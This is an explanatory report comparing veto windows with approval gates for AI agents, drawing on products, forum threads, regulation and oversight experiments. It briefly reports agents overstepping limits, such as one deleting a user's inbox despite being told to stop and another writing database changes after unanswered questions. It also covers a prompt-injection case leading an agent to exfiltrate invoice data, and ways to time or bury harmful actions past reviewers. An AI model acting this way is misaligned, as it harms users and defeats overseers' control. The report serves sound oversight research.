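# Veto windows for AI agents, where an action goes ahead unless someone objects in time

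## What a veto window is and when it beats asking for approval

A veto window is a set period after a planned action is announced, during which someone can stop it. If nobody does, the action goes ahead. Many ordinary institutions use this rule. In some places a building permit counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline, and many subscriptions renew unless the customer cancels. Some AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files) now use it too. They announce what they will do, wait, and act if nobody objects.

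The more familiar safeguard is an approval gate, which makes the action wait until someone says yes. OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and LangChain all offer some version of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent that pauses before a consequential action, shows a person what it intends to do, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. It adds that oversight of every action is already showing strain. An agent that takes hundreds of steps a day either sits idle waiting for its user or gets the user into the habit of clicking "yes" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. A veto window removes the idle time, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. Researchers have mostly studied people who supervise agents through approval gates, so much of the evidence on veto windows comes by analogy from older systems in which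 actions also go ahead unless someone objects.

### The parts of a veto window

Suppose an agent manages a small company's shared drive. At 2 p.m. it posts in the staff chat that it has found 340 files nobody has opened for two years and will delete them in ten minutes unless someone tells it to stop.

That message is the notice, and its wording and placement matter a good deal. "340 old files" gives a reader almost nothing to object to, but they might object if they saw a list with the folder of signed contracts near the top. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor ranks security messages from passive, such as an icon that changes colour, to active, such as a warning that blocks the user's work until they respond. A notice posted in a busy staff chat is close to the passive end.

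The clock here runs for ten minutes. It might start when the agent posts the message or when someone opens it, which makes a large difference for a person who spends the afternoon in meetings. The right to object could belong to the employee who asked for the clean-up, anyone in the chat, an administrator, or another program. Whoever holds that right is the reviewer. The proposer is whoever wants the action to go ahead, in this case the agent.

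The default is what happens if the reviewer says nothing before time runs out, and a countdown can come with either default. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, an early Microsoft assistant that read a user's email and offered to create appointments. If the user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a while (longer when it rated the user as more likely to want help), then disappeared without changing the calendar. *Right to History* (2026) describes an agent system that holds some actions for a person to decide on, and it also treats a hold that times out as a rejection. Both designs give notice and set a time limit, but neither is a veto window, because the action doesn't go ahead if the person says nothing. Liu (2026), in *LERA*, calls the two defaults "Default-Execute" and "Default-Block", and objects that most automated systems are Default-Execute,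 so they can still run without an approval step that is added on top.

Finally, a veto window is safer when the action can be undone. If the agent moves the files to a recycle bin that keeps them for a month, an employee who misses the message still has a month to restore them, whereas if it erases them permanently, the employee can save them only by objecting within the ten minutes.

### Levels 5, 6 and 7

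Engineers described veto windows long before there were language models. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reprints the usual condensed version. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, the approval gate, it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the veto window, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The paper also gives the names that military and aviation researchers tend to use, management-by-consent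 for level 5 and management-by-exception for level 6.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, puts an important boundary between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-point scale. The human remains the final authority up to level 5, but may not be from level 6 upwards. Inagaki does not conclude that level 6 is always wrong. For example, the chapter describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when the plane is about to hit the ground, and takes over the controls if the pilot does not respond. Requiring approval would make no sense there, because a pilot who fails to respond is the one who most needs the help. Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant, in which the expected completion time was shorter at level 6 than at level 5 or level 7.

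The rule most easily confused with a veto window is level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human. If an agent deletes the files at 14:00 and posts a message at 14:01, the user can only try to reverse the deletion. Level 7 isn't necessarily worse. Deleting to a recycle bin and reporting afterwards probably protects the contracts better than ten minutes' warning of a permanent deletion. But a veto window only protects them if someone can see the notice in time to object. When the agent posts its ten-minute notice at three in the morning, the staff find out after the files are gone, just as they would at level 7.

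### What a successful veto needs

For a veto to save the contracts, someone has to see the notice, read it before the ten minutes are up, understand that the deletion would do harm, and object. Then the objection has to take effect.

Cranor's framework covers most of this chain. It starts with attention switch (the person notices the message) and attention maintenance (the person stays with it long enough to take it in), followed by comprehension and knowing what to do in response. People fail at each of these steps. In an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most users never looked for the lock icon that marks a secure website. Repetition makes people habituate, so a message has less effect the more often they see it. Someone who has seen forty notices about harmless clean-ups is more likely to ignore the forty-first.

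The last step, where an objection has to stop the action, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a person can object in time and the agent can still carry on. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the model read, and no other software enforced it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) likewise distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the software around the model from those that exist only as written instructions. The study searched 1.53 million "skills", which are packages of instructions that agents load for particular tasks, and found that about one in seventeen contains a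 line that loosens human oversight, often by telling the agent to proceed without asking. Such a line can remove the notice itself, which leaves the reviewer no chance to object.

Every link has to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the five links holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain holds 59% of the time. At 80% each, it holds 33%.

The five links combine into two rates. The response rate is the share of notices on which a reviewer makes a decision before the window closes, which requires seeing the notice and reading it in time. The detection rate is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer recognises and stops, which requires understanding the notice, objecting, and the objection taking effect. If staff see 75% of the notices and read 80% of those in time, the response rate is 60%. If they recognise 65% of the harmful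 actions they read about, object to 85% of those, and 90% of the objections work, the detection rate is about 50%. The window then stops roughly 30% of harmful actions, even though each of the five individual rates is at least 65%.

(These are averages, and the failures behind them will tend to come in clumps. A reviewer on a flight misses every notice that arrives during it.)

### Comparing the two rules

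An approval gate has the same links, but if nobody sees the request or reads it in time, the action does not happen.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) shows how to compare a human with a machine at spotting failures by adding up the expected loss from each kind of mistake. The same method can compare a veto window with asking for approval. Let r be the response rate, p the share of proposed actions that are harmful, H the harm that one harmful action does, and B the loss from blocking a good one. Assume for now that reviewers answer equally often, catch the same share of harmful actions, and make the same number of mistaken objections under both rules.

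Whenever the reviewer does answer, the outcome is then the same under either rule, and so is the expected loss. The rules part ways only when the reviewer is silent, which happens with probability 1 − r. Under the veto window the silent case goes ahead, at an expected cost of pH. Under the approval gate it stays blocked, at an expected cost of (1 − p)B. So the window's extra expected loss per action is

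(1 − r)[pH − (1 − p)B].

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 clean-ups in a year and 1% of them are harmful. A harmful one takes 500 minutes to repair. If a good one is blocked, someone spends 2 minutes doing it by hand. Reviewers answer 60% of the time, catch 50% of the harmful actions they review, and never object by mistake.

Reviewers don't respond to 4 of the 10 harmful clean-ups, and they look at the other 6 but miss the harm in 3. Under the veto window, the 4 unreviewed clean-ups and the 3 missed ones all go ahead, which at 500 minutes each comes to 3,500 minutes. Under the approval gate, only the 3 missed ones go ahead, for 1,500 minutes, but the gate also blocks 396 of the 990 good clean-ups because nobody responds. Those add 2 minutes each, or 792 minutes, for a total of 2,292. The table compares these totals with those of two cruder policies, letting the agent act with no review and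 forbidding it to delete anything.

| Rule | Harmful actions that go ahead | Good actions blocked | Loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Veto window | 7 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Approval gate | 3 | 396 | 2,292 |
| Ban on deletions | 0 | 990 | 1,980 |

The gate loses the company 1,208 fewer minutes than the window, as the formula predicts. In the last row, where reviewers catch only half of the bad deletions they see, banning deletions altogether would be better than either, because an action that a reviewer looks at loses the company 2.5 minutes on average and one that stays blocked loses it 1.98. The gate is better than a ban only when the detection rate is above about 60%. Below that, getting reviewers to answer more often makes the gate worse.

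The detection rate does not appear in the formula, and the response rate changes only the size of the gap between the window and the gate. Which one is better depends on the sign of pH − (1 − p)B. The window is better when p is below B/(H + B), which is about one harmful action in 250 when H is 500 and B is 2. Horvitz derived a similar threshold for software that is unsure what its user wants. The software should act only when the expected value of acting is higher than that of doing nothing, and the two are equal at some probability. With these values of H and B, the agent would need to be about 99.6% sure that a deletion was harmless before treating silence as permission. Horvitz also found a middle range in which asking the user is better than either acting or doing nothing. Under a veto window or an approval gate, the agent has already asked, so the threshold determines what should happen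 if no one answers.

Few users know whether one in 100 of their agent's actions is harmful or one in 1,000, and the choice between the two rules can depend on that. H is easier to reduce. If the agent moves files to a recycle bin, so that a wrong deletion takes 50 minutes to put right instead of 500, the window's loss drops to 350 minutes. The gate still blocks 396 good clean-ups and loses 942 minutes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this sort of design, with agents using drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a matching rule of thumb that irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending email, always warrant approval and reversible ones generally do not. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it leaves out p and B, and B can be enormous, as in the fighter pilot example, where an approval gate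 would block the action that saves the aircraft.

B also depends on how much a delay matters, because silence under a gate often delays an action rather than preventing it. A day's delay hardly matters for a clean-up of old files, but it may matter a lot for a payment due at five o'clock. A veto window also delays every action until the window closes, including the many that a reviewer would have approved immediately. Because p, H and B all vary with the kind of work, no single rule is right for an agent that does several kinds.

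### Where the simple model fails

The derivation assumed that reviewers behave alike under both rules, but they may well not. Under an approval gate, the agent's work stops until someone answers, so reviewers have a reason to answer but also to approve quickly. If the gate raises the response rate to 95% and approval fatigue lowers the detection rate to 20%, 7.6 of the 10 harmful clean-ups go ahead and the gate's loss rises to 3,899 minutes, which is worse than the window's 3,500. The window's loss could also rise, because reviewers can ignore a notice without consequences for themselves that day. If its response rate falls to 20%, its loss rises to 4,500 minutes.

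There is some evidence that the way a decision is set up affects what people decide. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions and overstepped the user's request in 7 of them. Some participants approved or refused each action, some had a model review the actions for them, and some wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never"). The people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who ruled on every action. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in their group, so the difference was mostly not due to rules letting actions through automatically. Yan cautions that the designs differ in several ways at once, so the result can't be attributed to any one feature. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that people would behave the same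 way under a veto window as under approval, but none of the designs was a veto window, so it doesn't show how their behaviour would differ.

Cummings and Mitchell studied a closer case, in which operators supervised simulated drones under a veto rule. They suspected that the operators had become complacent, and they warned against the rule where a wrong action would have very serious consequences. But the study had only twelve participants across four designs, and the difference in wrong firings was not statistically significant.

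The model also uses the same response rate for harmful and harmless actions. That is accurate only if an action's timing is unrelated to whether it is harmful. Suppose staff answer 90% of the notices that arrive by day and 10% of those that arrive at night, and that 625 of the 1,000 arrive by day. The average response rate is still 60%. But if all 10 harmful clean-ups come at night, reviewers look at only one of them on average, and they catch it half the time. The window's loss then rises from 3,500 minutes to 4,750.

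A proposer who can choose the moment therefore faces the lowest response rate of the day, and the average is no guide to how well the window works against it. The proposer doesn't need to be malicious. An agent that saves its big clean-ups for the small hours, when the drive is quiet, has the same effect. (Where cheating pays, as on some blockchains, the designers have to worry about who will bother to check at all.)

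The same timing works against the proposer under an approval gate. Nearly all of the harmful clean-ups are blocked because no one approves them at night, and the gate's loss falls from 2,292 minutes to 1,032. A proposer who wanted to get something past a gate would instead submit it when the reviewer has thirty requests to clear before going home.

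## AI agents that go ahead when nobody answers

Several companies sell agents with a veto window or something close to one. Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules are coding agents that take a user's description of a change to a program, draw up a plan and then write the code. HiveMQ sells software that passes data between industrial machines, and its agents act on that data, for instance by changing the level at which a sensor raises an alarm. The details below come from the companies' guides: Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* and HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*.

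| Agent | What it announces | How long it waits | Where the notice appears | How to make it wait for a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | A plan, often with links to the relevant code | 30 seconds by default | In the working session | Click "Wait for my approval", or change the default in the settings |
| Jules | A plan, in steps that the user can expand | Google gives no length | On the task's page | Google describes no setting, but the timer is for users who navigate away |
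| HiveMQ ("supervised" actions) | A single action, such as a new alarm threshold | 5 minutes by default | In a banner on the agent's page, with an optional notification | Set the timeout action to "Reject" |

### Devin, Jules and HiveMQ

Thirty seconds is short for what Devin's users have to check. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they can read 120 words in that time, without opening any of the links to the code. Devin may well have missed something, because its first search uses an index of the project's main branch, which Cognition warns can miss very recent changes. A user who knows that a colleague rewrote the payment module that morning could spot the problem, but only if they are at the screen. A user who is away can't click the "Wait for my approval" button, so they need to have changed the setting beforehand.

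Google says the timer in Jules means users have "no need to babysit" the agent. The timer runs for users who have navigated away, who are also the least likely to see the plan and object. In January 2026 Google added a second agent that, before Jules runs any code, criticises and refines every plan that doesn't require a person's approval. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failures.

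That figure is hard to interpret without the failure rate before the change. If it is a relative reduction, and Jules used to fail at 20 tasks in 100, it now fails at about 18. It also doesn't measure how often harmful plans are detected, because an agent can succeed at a harmful task, such as deleting the wrong table. A second agent may catch a badly built plan, but it is less likely to know what the user forgot to mention.

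Mistakes by either coding agent are usually reversible. Jules works on a copy of the project in a virtual machine, and programmers normally keep old versions of their code, so a bad plan is more likely to waste an hour than to destroy anything. This stops being true when an agent can reach a live database.

A new HiveMQ agent, which can affect a factory, asks for no approval until an administrator moves some of its actions into a "supervised" or "controlled" lane. If nobody answers a supervised request within five minutes, the default is "Continue", and the agent acts "as if a person approved it". HiveMQ recommends the supervised lane for reversible actions. It asks administrators to consider how long it would take to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before then. An email to a customer and a command to a production line both fail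 that test, so HiveMQ puts them in the controlled lane.

The wording of the notice could lead an operator to miss the chance to object. HiveMQ's sample question for a supervised change begins "I adjusted the threshold" and ends "Was this appropriate?", and one of the possible answers is to revert. An operator who read that would think the change had already happened, as at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and might put off answering. But the agent is still waiting, and it will make the change when the five minutes are up unless the operator objects.

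The settings are easy to get wrong too. HiveMQ states that a controlled action runs only after someone approves it. But the general timeout action, which applies to every lane without its own setting, defaults to "Continue", and HiveMQ tells administrators to set "Reject" for controlled actions. An administrator who chooses the controlled lane but doesn't change the timeout action may get a veto window instead of the approval gate they wanted.

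Some agents run overnight, when requests can expire before anyone sees them. HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or setting a short timeout with "Continue", which lets the action go ahead when the time runs out. With the last option, nobody is there to object during the veto window, and HiveMQ restricts it to actions that "tolerate an unapproved run". Requests can also pile up. An agent that runs every minute and waits five minutes for each answer can have five requests open at once.

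### Cursor tries both defaults

In Plan mode, the agent built into the code editor Cursor is supposed to work out a plan with the user before it touches any code, and it often asks questions along the way. In early 2026 a user reported on Cursor's forum, in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, that when questions timed out, the agent built the plan and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor's staff called this a known issue, and the best workaround they could offer was to answer before the timeout.

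This was worse than an ordinary veto window, because the agent had asked a question rather than announcing an action. The user could not know what would happen if they didn't answer, or when. Yuguo (2026), who had the same problem in May, asked Cursor for a visible countdown.

In the thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, Cursor's staff explained that the software reports a timeout to the model as a skip, so the model can't tell whether the user declined to answer or was still thinking. The user who started the thread had faced as many as ten questions at once and lost the answers they had already written. The staff defended the behaviour as the best default for most users.

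In another thread, however, *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, the staff called it a bug when the agent carried on past an unanswered question. The user skizadi_yahoo had written a standing rule telling the agent to wait, but it skipped the questions anyway. The staff replied that a rule could not reliably prevent this, because the software could lose track of the fact that it was waiting. The inbox case that Yan describes had the same weakness.

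Removing the timer took more than one attempt. In June 2026, in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, the staff told a user that recent versions no longer skipped questions. The user then tested the latest version by touching nothing, by leaving an answer half typed, and by selecting an option without pressing "Continue". The agent skipped the question every time. The question panel stayed on the screen afterwards, but anything the user submitted there had no effect, so someone could type an objection and believe they had stopped the agent.

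By August, users were complaining about the opposite default, where an unanswered request does not go ahead. Cursor asks for approval before the agent switches modes, and that request expires after 15 seconds. In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user described telling the agent to go ahead with a plan and then letting the approval prompt expire. The agent received a message saying that the user had rejected the switch and that it should not try again. It stayed in Plan mode, unable to edit code, until the user switched modes by hand. This is a nuisance, but much less serious than an unwanted change to a database.

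Refusing by default can also remove a safeguard. The user who wrote *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough* had explicitly asked for Plan mode and then turned to another task. The approval prompt expired, Cursor counted that as a refusal, and the agent skipped Plan mode. Refusing by default is cautious only when the agent is asking to do something riskier than what it will do if refused.

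Users also complained when agents waited indefinitely. In *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, a user thought a long job had frozen, and the staff explained that the agent pauses when it asks a question. All of these reports come from a support forum, where people who are happy with a timer have little reason to post, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does.

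### Why developers add timers

In mid-2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also began answering its own multiple-choice questions if the user took more than 60 seconds to reply. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) is a user's account of stopping to think about a question and looking back to find that the agent had already chosen. This happened three times before the user discovered it was a feature. In July Anthropic changed the default so that questions wait for an answer, and users who want a timeout now have to turn it on.

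Thariq, the engineer behind the feature, apologised on the forum Hacker News and explained that users had complained about questions unexpectedly holding up long jobs. Thariq had not really intended the question tool as a safety gate, though some users had come to treat it as one. A commenter described the same problem. They had left Claude with what should have been hours of work and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask something.

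OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can put a 60-second timer on its questions too. According to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, Codex had no built-in setting to turn the timer off as of 31 July 2026. Mercer distinguishes these timed questions from requests for permission to run a command or edit a file, but the answer to a question can matter just as much as a permission. If an agent asks which of two databases to use and then picks one itself, it may overwrite the one the user wanted to keep.

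Timers may also keep people from abandoning oversight. A user who is tired of interruptions can often turn approvals off, and for someone who would do that, the alternative to a veto window is no review. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, although they also interrupt agents more often. With the losses from the shared-drive example, average losses would be lower with a window than with a gate if more than about 45% of companies with a gate eventually turned it off and none turned off a window. That makes a decent case for a timer that users choose, but it doesn't justify turning one on for people who thought they had a gate.

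Having a program review the actions is another way to avoid idle time, and it doesn't treat silence as consent. OpenAI describes one for Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can affect. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person who gets three requests instead of 720 has time to read them properly. But the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, so it's better evidence that the reviewer reduces interruptions than that it prevents harm.

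### Frameworks that refuse by default

Some oversight tools for agents treat silence as a refusal. The framework Drako pauses an agent before a risky action, such as a payment or a query that touches more than 1,000 records, and alerts a supervisor by email or Slack. In its sample configuration, Drako blocks the action if the supervisor doesn't answer within 30 minutes. A developer can change the default to "allow", but the documentation includes a warning that the agent will then proceed without approval whenever the on-call team is unavailable.

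Amazon's cloud division gives similar advice in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It warns against approval steps with no timeout, because agents then stall indefinitely, and against sending every action to a person, which leads to rubber-stamping. If the first reviewer doesn't answer, AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, or else falling back on something safe, which typically means blocking the action. Passing it on can help a lot. If each of two reviewers answers 60% of the time, independently, at least one of them answers 84% of the time. (The gain disappears if both are asleep.)

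An agent built with Anthropic's developer toolkit pauses until the developer's application returns a response, according to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*. The developer therefore decides whether the agent goes ahead when nobody answers.

Blocking isn't always the safe choice. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent finds that products are failing quality checks and asks to stop the production line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the request and the line keeps running. As with the fighter pilot, blocking a good action here could do more harm than allowing a bad one.

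### What law and guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The requirement does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

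Many of the agents described above will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by what they do. It classifies recruitment agents as high-risk, but for coding agents it lists only the AI Act's article on transparency.

Article 14 has no general rule about whether a system may act when nobody responds. It does rule out a veto window for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, because two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exceptions). For other high-risk systems, a provider could argue that a window with a working stop button is enough, because the article requires only that people be able to intervene. A regulator might reply that a thirty-second window at 3 a.m. gives nobody a real chance to do so.

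Technical standards may eventually settle this, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Drako advertises that its approval step satisfies Article 14, but there is not yet a finished oversight standard to check that claim against. HiveMQ advises administrators to have the agent reject the action on timeout where the law requires a recorded human decision.

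In the Singapore Consensus, which is non-binding guidance, Bengio and colleagues recommend that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also accept looser methods, such as monitoring an agent as it works or reviewing its actions in batches. They want the controls for stopping an agent to be separate from its reasoning, which would make a late objection more likely to work.

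Bengio and colleagues' principles on human oversight and on interrupting agents include no rule about timeouts. The closest is the explicit, recorded decision mentioned earlier, and silence is not such a decision. But that reflects how certain products work, and Devin, Jules and HiveMQ's supervised lane work differently. Bengio and colleagues also write that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", which is hard to reconcile with a timer that is already running in a user's first session.

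## How often people supervising AI agents catch a harmful action

A reviewer who sees a notice in time can still let a harmful action through, and in the largest experiment so far most participants did. Researchers have tested people who approve an agent's actions, watch it work or check its finished work. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on people supervising an AI agent under a countdown, so the evidence on veto windows is indirect.

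### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment with Claude Code, which asked for permission to run its commands. Partway through each session, one of these prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

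Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in the user's place in "auto mode", and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Testers had to answer the prompt one way or the other, so 13.6% is a detection rate. The shared-drive example assumed a rate of 50%. If the rate were 13.6% and staff still answered 60% of requests, an approval gate would stop an average of 4.8 of the 10 harmful clean-ups, 4 of them only because nobody answered. A veto window would stop only the 0.8 that staff caught.

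People may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in real work, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and a destructive command in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. But the test command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful action in a real project may look routine. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked quickly. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the harmful ones.

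Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its plans, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. Only an enormous bias could explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but a modest one could make a true rate of 25% appear to be 13.6%.

### Rare harms and short prompts

In other experiments people caught far more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each ruled on 12 requests from an agent. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. In Yan's simulated day, people who ruled on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach.

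The biggest difference is probably how common the harmful requests were. They made up half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one in a whole session. Someone who has just refused a request has a reason to read the next one carefully. People searching images also miss more targets when targets are rare. Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary use in this respect, because people are unlikely to keep using an agent that proposes something harmful every other time.

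The experiments also counted different things as failures. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who decided whether to allow every action let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Even a careful reader can't spot some harmful actions from the approval request alone. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Halfway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the file name is unremarkable, and the request doesn't show that the agent copied the wrong data several steps earlier.

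To see whether more information would help, they gave four groups of 20 people different prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
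| The same facts, organised around what the action would bring about | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. But people need time to read the extra information, and with either of the fuller prompts, more than half the decisions took longer than the 30 seconds Devin allows by default. A countdown might make people decide faster, though probably with more mistakes.

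### Asking less often, and about larger decisions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they catch harmful actions, because if one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence that they don't click "yes" to everything.

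Plans come up less often than commands, cover more work, and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. Any of these could explain the difference, and Anthropic's figures can't show which do. Many of the rejections were probably made because the user disagreed with how the agent would do the job rather than because they noticed a danger. Still, the difference is a reason to attach a veto window to a plan, as Devin and Jules do, rather than to every command.

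A plan can look sensible while the work goes wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge whether the agent's finished answers were right. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. The summaries came with different tasks, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide, but a plan also describes a process and could mislead in the same way.

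In Yan's experiment, asking people less often didn't make them more careful. For one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions itself and sent the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that overstepped the user's request. This group blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed all 18. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the drop among Anthropic's testers came after dozens of prompts.

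Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what fatigue would imply for how often an agent should ask. In Turan's model, a program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. After ℓ reviews the chance is

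r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. The program therefore has to ask often enough to get dangerous actions reviewed without using up the reviewer's attention on harmless ones. On Turan's 125 sample actions, with C = 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

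This result comes from a simulation and follows from the fatigue curve Turan chose. The simulated reviewer catches everything at the start, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The testers' later fall to 5% gives some support for the curve's downward slope, but not for its exact shape.

In the same model, a proposer could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the program sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends 26%, the attack never works with fewer than about 100. A gate at least makes the attacker wait while the reviewer clicks through the actions, but under a veto window they go ahead without any clicks once the time to object runs out.

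### Classifiers as reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of them. Using both a person and the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than the experiment, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, and the rates cover only flagged sessions.

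Classifiers do worse when the dangerous actions are less obvious. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%. Turan's sample was harder still because it included many ambiguous and disguised actions. The program that scored them could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one too.

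Aside from not getting tired, a classifier can have the advantage of keeping track of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and never relies on the agent's own account. It detected 89% of 120 violations, including cases like the invoice file. When they let it block actions, the share of one agent's runs that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43% to 5%.

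Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the 13.6% detection rate. Someone who reviews one such change a week is in a very different position from a tester responding to a fiftieth prompt in one afternoon.

### When no click is needed

People could stop a smaller share of harmful actions with a veto window than with an approval prompt, because the action goes ahead even if they never look at the notice. This makes no difference for people who approve prompts by reflex, since they would let the action through either way. But some of the minority who read approval prompts would miss a veto notice.

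Veto windows could also help, because reviewers have to click only when they object and can otherwise keep working. If this leaves them less tired, they may recognise more of the harmful actions they see. But they still get notices, and they can get used to ignoring those too.

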